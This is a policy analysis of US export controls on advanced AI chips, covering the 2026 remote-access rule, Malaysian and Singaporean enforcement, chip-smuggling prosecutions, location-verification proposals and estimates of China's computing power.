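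Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but "contestable". An operator that installed its servers in 2024 and rented them to a Chinese company the same year could point out that BIS had said for 15 years that renting was not an export. The operator also has not changed the use of its chips since the rule appeared, so it is hard to identify the transfer that needs a license. BIS can deny the operator more chips, but it would have a much weaker case for punishing the old rental. The law firm also raises a question about how the deadline applies to operators that serve recommender systems.

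### Licenses for five countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement is based on destination, so it has no minimum size and does not depend on who rents the chips. A supplier needs a license to send a Malaysian bank even one H100 server to run its own chatbot. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored older license requirements for many other countries, including Vietnam and the Gulf states.

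Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the five-country requirement if the supplier files reports. These are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exclusion does not protect them from section 744.24. The examples below assume an order of H100s that the supplier fully understands:

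| Buyer and site | Main user | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian businesses | No, but the supplier reports the sale |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the end use |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian businesses | Yes, because of the destination |
| German company in Germany | German businesses | No |
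| German company in Germany | Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the end use |
| German company in Germany | Chinese retailer's recommender system | No, because of the exemption |

American cloud companies gain an advantage over local competitors because they can add servers in Johor without waiting for BIS. The security argument for this is that BIS can punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. But the delay also affects well-run Malaysian companies with only local customers.

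BIS also tightened its rules for chip factories and packaging companies because it wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries that design advanced chips and have them made abroad. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data center chips unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

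BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The possible consequences it listed were import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, and export bans on the foreign companies involved. This approach is similar to the comparable-law conditions in the MATCH Act and the moratorium bill, but looser. A government does not have to pass any particular law, but it could lose access to chips if Washington thinks it is tolerating evasion. In its explanation, BIS does not specify how much evasion a country would have to allow to face these consequences, or how a country could show that it was trying to prevent evasion.

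### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most to lose in the short run because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators on November 18 to comply. He also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

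The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for guidance and support for companies dealing with the new licenses.

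By December 1, Malaysia's government was objecting more openly. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The five-country requirement does nearly the opposite, since BIS excluded American companies from it. Anwar's position makes more sense as a defense of Malaysia's right to host Chinese companies. Although he cannot make BIS grant a license, he can decline to help it find out who is using the servers.

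The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari told parliament the same day that Malaysia lacked records of who was buying the chips and had asked the United States for the names. License applications and monthly reports will give BIS a good list of buyers in Malaysia, and the Malaysian authorities need something like it to investigate reexports. US law generally keeps license information confidential, but the Secretary of Commerce can release it in the national interest. It would be unreasonable for the United States to punish Malaysia for tolerating evasion while withholding the information Malaysia had requested to prevent it. Malaysia could also collect much of this information itself by requiring data centers to declare their chips and customers as a condition of approval.

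### Who wrote the rule, and whether BIS had the power

The rule's supporters in Congress saw it as overdue. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said it closed "dangerous export control loopholes" that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

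BIS said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the departments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce issued the rule, so its origin probably does not make it invalid. But BIS's licensing officers must now interpret terms that others chose, which could slow their answers to questions like Malaysia's.

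*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS, relying on the 2018 Act, published the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

Critics can use the Remote Access Security Act to argue that BIS lacks authority over remote access, since 369 members of the House voted to give it that power. The Act's supporters said it was necessary because existing controls did not cover the cloud, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) refers to what many see as a gap in BIS's powers.

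BIS has a good legal position on new shipments, because Congress let it control exports according to their end use, and a server on its way to Johor is plainly an export. Its position is weaker when an operator signs a new tenant for servers it already has. The operator could argue that the end use hasn't changed, because it is still renting out computing power. BIS would reply that renting to a Malaysian bank and renting to a Chinese AI laboratory are different uses. A court might well accept BIS's argument, if it agreed to hear the case at all, because the statute's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use. Passing the bill would settle most of this dispute and would also let BIS deal with rentals inside the United States.

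Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as important subjects for comments. Cloud companies have a reasonable case for a higher limit, because three racks of current hardware is a small order and fewer racks will reach the limit as chips improve. Supporters of tight controls can reply that 758 H100s were enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, and that better training methods make each chip more useful. Raising the limit would spare many ordinary customers, but it would let a developer rent more computing power from each of the ten operators in the earlier example. A limit on each customer's total across all operators would address that problem. To enforce it, BIS would need operators to report their restricted customers, even those below the threshold, because no operator can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

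## Diversion through third countries and the limits of enforcement

American reexport rules apply to a controlled server wherever it goes. But BIS can't enforce them until it learns about a sale, and prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest or goods they can seize. The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest that enforcement works best when part of the deal happens in the United States, and that it often fails once the servers have reached a warehouse in Southeast Asia.

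### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with scheming to divert Nvidia-equipped servers worth roughly $2.5 billion or more to China. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, a manufacturer in San Jose, California. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang had worked there, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker.

Prosecutors allege that the men used a pass-through company to hide the customers in China, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). After the real servers shipped, they allegedly set out non-working "dummy" machines to pass US inspections, as The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) also reported. If so, the inspectors confirmed the number and location of the machines, but not that they were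 the servers Super Micro had sold.

Sun pleaded guilty in October and admitted breaking export control rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The allegations against the other two men remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says that the men's actions broke its policies and that it is cooperating.

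### Chips bought inside the United States

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a small company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling. He admitted that he and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to China and seized over $50 million in hardware and cash.

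In a larger, still unproven case, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on October 1, 2026. The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, and he faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

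In these cases, the buyers got chips legally from American suppliers and diverted them later. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) sees this as a limit of controls that focus on the first sale. A sale from one company in California to another is not an export, so the seller needs no license and BIS does not review the deal. The first document BIS could check is the export filing, which the smuggler writes.

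Some resales of this kind may be legal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Before November 2026, a Malaysian-owned buyer in Malaysia generally needed no license, regardless of who owned the seller.

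### Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024, after monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

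Suppliers also had doubts about Megaspeed. Around late February 2025, the server maker in the New York case put a compliance hold on the company. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

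BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after the inspection and days after the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that any of them had diverted chips. Supplying them with anything subject to the EAR now requires a license, with a presumption of denial. Before the listing, suppliers unaware of the investigation had no Entity List entry to warn them. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting Megaspeed, but the delay left it free to look for other sellers.

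On December 8, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case in a new indictment. It added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and alleged diversion "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and used his own companies to hide who wanted them. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

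Prosecutors also allege that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the manufacturer's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order would contain more than 8,000 chips, over ten times the threshold in the remote access rule. It is unclear how many of the servers were delivered.

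No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company says that its business is lawful and that it is looking into its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to find out. Inquisitr reported that the indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. Shao is a fugitive, and The Associated Press reported that he is believed to be in China.

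Singapore's investigation has so far produced less. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses involving suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors there need a local offense, such as fraud, to charge someone who breaches the EAR. In February 2025, they charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Malaysia has come closer to matching the American rules. Since July 2025, it has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. Malaysian customs officers can therefore enforce a local law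 when a server leaves the country, but the permit requirement does not cover transfers within Malaysia.

Malaysia and Singapore increased their investigations into Nvidia AI chips in November 2026, when a Chinese national was facing charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

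### How many chips get through

If the charges are true, court cases give a rough lower limit on diversion. Faisal counts about $974 million of hardware in four federal cases. The Super Micro case alone involves $2.5 billion, so that total presumably includes only the roughly $510 million worth of its servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, the four cases cover about 16,000 to 26,000 chips. Counting the full $2.5 billion for Super Micro raises the estimate to about 47,000 to 79,000.

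Researchers who try to include undetected smuggling get higher numbers:

- **2024:** The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China. Its median was 140,000. It relied heavily on press reports of individual deals.
- **Spring 2025:** The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in about three months. It used sales contracts, company filings and interviews. At about half a million dollars a server, that is some 16,000 chips.
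- **Total through 2025:** Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

The ranges are wide because nobody can observe the total. Dealers exaggerate their stock, and two reporters may describe the same shipment without knowing it. A deal that no reporter or investigator noticed leaves only indirect evidence, such as a country importing more chips than its known data centers account for. The extra chips might be in China, in a warehouse or in an unannounced data center.

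Even the lowest of these estimates represents enough computing power to train a serious model. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but he recently told senators that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

### A small agency

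BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. For 2026 the administration asked for about $303 million, and Congress provided roughly $235 million. The 2026 amount pays for the whole agency, including licensing, and is less than the alleged value of the servers in the California case. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) similarly contrasts the smuggling with the agency's resources.

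About a dozen BIS export control officers work abroad. When the Center for a New American Security examined the problem in 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled product in dozens of countries.

The licenses and reports that BIS now requires for five countries will give it more information, but people still have to read the applications and visit the sites. If BIS takes on more licensing work without adding inspectors, it could have better records of the chips' intended destinations but know little more about where they are.

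### What suppliers can catch

Supplier due diligence stopped Megaspeed from buying under its own name, but the later order allegedly came through another company, so checking the named purchaser was not enough. A supplier can also ask for proof of a site with enough power to run the servers, which a trading company that never intends to switch them on would struggle to provide.

But a questionnaire would not have helped if, as prosecutors allege, a senior insider already knew the answer. Compliance staff need the power to block an order that an executive wants and to investigate new customers that appear soon after a refusal. Manufacturers have a strong reason to give them this power because, under BIS's guidance, one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

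A supplier that refuses a customer generally does not have to tell BIS, and the customer can try a competitor. BIS already knew about Megaspeed, but a duty to report large refused orders would help it find buyers it has not heard of. But it would also put some honest start-ups under suspicion because they could not produce the right paperwork.

### The foundry due diligence rule

Diversion can also begin at the chip factory. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which US rules had barred from supplying Huawei. The design matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

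That month BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule for contract chipmakers like TSMC and the companies that package their chips. It requires them to presume that a logic chip made with a process of 16 nanometers or less is a controlled AI chip for data centers. They can overcome the presumption in either of two main ways:

- The designer is a company that BIS has approved or authorized.
- The chipmaker or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS allows higher limits in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory.

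An H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a recent phone processor has about 20 billion. If an unknown designer says it is ordering phone chips, the packaging company can check that claim against the chip's transistor count. This is a much better check than a signed statement about end use, and it addresses orders like Sophgo's.

The rule would have made no difference to the server cases, because Nvidia did design those chips and TSMC had no reason to doubt who had ordered them. The rule also burdens small designers from friendly countries, who must obtain approval or work with an approved packaging company to make a large chip.

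### Inspecting more than once

A single visit shows only what is in a building that day. The alleged dummy servers are a good reason for inspectors to return unannounced and to test machines instead of counting them.

Testing does not have to take long. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. At five minutes each, one inspector would need 176 hours to test them all. But if one server in ten were a fake, a random sample of 30 would very probably include at least one:

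1 − 0.9³⁰ = about 96%

If every server were a dummy, an inspector could discover this by switching on just one. The inspector must choose which servers to test and match each chip's electronic identity to the sales records. Otherwise, the operator could show the same few working servers at several sites.

Inspection would work well in the Super Micro case as alleged. At Megaspeed it would help only if the chips had left. Inspectors also need the host government's consent, which Singapore gave in June 2025. BIS has one officer for a whole region, so it needs a way to choose which buildings to visit.

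### How a chip's response time limits its distance

Location verification could provide that. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance:

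Maximum distance = response time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip registered in Johor answers in 4 milliseconds:

4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers

Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Even at the speed of light, a response from a chip there would take at least about 13 milliseconds, so the 4-millisecond response rules out that location. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and the chip needs time to sign its response. These delays can only make the chip appear farther away than it is.

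A slow answer could mean that the chip is in China or that the network is congested. The method also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need an answer in under a millisecond to rule out China. The key must also stay inside the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

The method would be very strong against the alleged dummy servers, because a replica without the original chips has no keys and cannot respond. Smugglers could keep the real chips offline, but BIS or the manufacturer would notice that hundreds of chips had stopped responding at once and could send an inspector or stop further sales. In Hsu's case, verification might have exposed the first shipments in time to prevent later ones, although it would not have recovered any chips.

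It would not reveal who is using a chip, so a server in Johor that a developer in Shanghai rents would pass.

### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia was more optimistic in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, recalled its representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this." They did not put it in writing. But Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from communication delays. The software makes it hard to argue that the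 basic method is infeasible, although a location check that must withstand a determined smuggler is harder to build than a tool for cooperative customers.

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that building "backdoors" or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a way in. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected security risks in the H20. The usual reply, which is right in principle, is that a location check needs neither feature because it does not have to read a customer's data or be able to turn the chip off. But a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that the software does only what the manufacturer says, so independent audits and published code would matter a great deal.

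Privacy is also a problem, though a smaller one, because a company or a defense ministry may not want a foreign government to know where its computers are. The system could store only whether each chip passed, and the manufacturer would share the details only if a chip failed. Some secure data centers have no internet connection and would need inspections instead.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The revised bill would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

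That version would let Commerce choose site inspections or statements from companies instead of location checks by response time. In the Super Micro case as alleged, a statement from the buyer would have been another false document. Rehman also objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections because an operator could prepare for them, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Commerce could solve this in its rules, since "periodic" does not require a fixed schedule.

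The act is one of three chip bills in the annual defense bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll reported that the House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers. If the bill becomes law this month and the committee's deadline is unchanged, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

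## What the controls did to China's supply of computing power

The United States has barred sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the best available test of whether denying a country hardware limits its AI computing. The test is imperfect because for the first year Nvidia could still sell China chips that were nearly as good, BIS allowed sales of the weaker H20 until April 2025, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Even so, China has far less computing power than the United States, though about three times as much as its own chip designers have supplied.

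### Where the chips came from

The most detailed public count of China's computing power is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The article measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its speed at 8-bit calculations divided by the H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
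| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the total to about 3 million.

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Chinese buyers bought roughly 198,000 A100s before the controls. When BIS restricted that chip, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 with slower chip-to-chip connections and sold China about 237,000 of them in a year. After BIS restricted those, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s. The few H200s delivered since then would add little to the total.

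Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100s because the unit does not count memory bandwidth. The H20 has fast memory, which makes it well suited to running trained models. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same H20s would equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. China may therefore be much better equipped to run models than to train them.

A companion article in ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The article estimates that running models keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment, and raises this to 431,000 to allow for idle time. It adds 128,000 for training, then divides the sum by 20%, the share of all China's chips that it assumes are working at a given moment. That seems to count idle time twice. Averaged over the year, the article's training figure amounts to about 34,000 busy chips, so the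 calculation should probably be:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 20% = about 1.4 million

That is half the published answer, although the 20% is itself a guess.

China's industry ministry puts the country's computing power at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion calculations a second. If the ministry measured this at 16 bits, as Chinese officials usually do for AI computing, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million inside China. The ministry's figure is more than 6,000 times the computing power of China's machines on the Top500 list, which led some experts to suspect a "dark pool" of computing, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). But the Top500 ranks machines by 64-bit speed and leaves out any machine whose owner doesn't enter it. Outside counts of individual Chinese data centers are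 lower, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Five American companies owned more than 70%. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips.

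### Renting in Malaysia, Singapore and Japan

Rental is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. The known deals are big:

- ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of 2.5 H100s per B200, the cluster is nearly 120 times the threshold that BIS later set for remote access.
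- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 50 times the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.
- Alibaba and ByteDance leased data centers in Singapore and Malaysia to train their Qwen and Doubao models, the Financial Times reported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

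ByteDance also rents from Oracle. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits that relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. Across Asia and the Pacific, Chinese companies account for about 30% of demand from the largest cloud and platform companies, according to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*. They were still expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in August 2026, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). BIS restricted the practice three months later.

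Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much American computing power China rents from them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is roughly all the computing power that cloud companies had left to rent after the leading American laboratories took their share, so it would leave almost nothing for other customers. King thinks the true total is probably near the lower figure, if the reports are accurate.

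The delay in sending data probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using distant chips for large training runs. The chips in a training run have to be close to one another, but the engineers can be in another country, and the reports about Qwen and Doubao suggest that Chinese companies have been training this way. ChinaTalk's supply article cites the delay as a reason to doubt that they can, but one of its readers pointed to a more likely obstacle, Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad.

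The remote access rule therefore threatens about a third of China's estimated supply. Chinese technology companies feared its effects as soon as it appeared, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years. Many operators will need licenses to honor those contracts, and it is too early to tell how many BIS will grant.

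### How Chinese are China's chips?

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, around half of all domestic shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with about 265,000, and firms such as Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon sold smaller numbers.

Many of Huawei's chips depended on a stockpile of foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. TSMC made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules, according to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two:

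600,000 + (2 × 650,000) = 1.9 million dies

So TSMC could have made the dies for every one of these chips. Chinese factories certainly made some, but the sales figures do not show how many. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its foreign stockpile during 2026, so production in 2027 will be a better test of what China can make by itself.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, and it is hard to make. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how the company has coped:

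| Chip | Units | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but did not say who made it.

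Manufacturing yield, the share of dies that work, is another constraint. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. If a factory averaged one fatal defect for every 5 square centimeters of silicon, roughly 26% of the 910C's dies (about 6.65 square centimeters each) would work, compared with roughly 45% of the Ascend 950's (about 4 square centimeters each). Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller, although this made the 950 slower than the 910C. The 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

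The supply of dies is probably not Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, and estimates that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using the high estimate for Huawei and the low one for Nvidia. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% in 2028, because Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for 99 times as much computing in total.

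Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them and using more electricity. Its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 server needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so it can sustain the extra use. But Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

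### Few signs of exports

There is little public evidence that Chinese companies are selling AI chips abroad in large numbers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. BIS had warned that month that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

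Scarcity may deter chip exports more than the warning does. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 GB300s planned for the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of Huawei's total output that year. Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so each chip it exports leaves one fewer for them. Beijing might accept that to win a foreign government's business, but it could not do so often.

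### The dispute over the effect

McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argues that Huawei's low output is evidence that the controls work. DeepSeek has repeatedly said, including in a December 2025 technical paper, that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. American cloud companies were then investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. McGuire also predicted that even under aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a figure close to Epoch AI's later estimate.

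The gap in spending probably isn't due entirely to the controls. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without controls. But a company that can't get chips also has trouble earning money from AI. Earlier sales offer a rough way to separate the two effects. McGuire says that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, although that included products other than AI chips. If China had kept a similar share of AI chips, it would now have about twice the 10% that customs records suggest.

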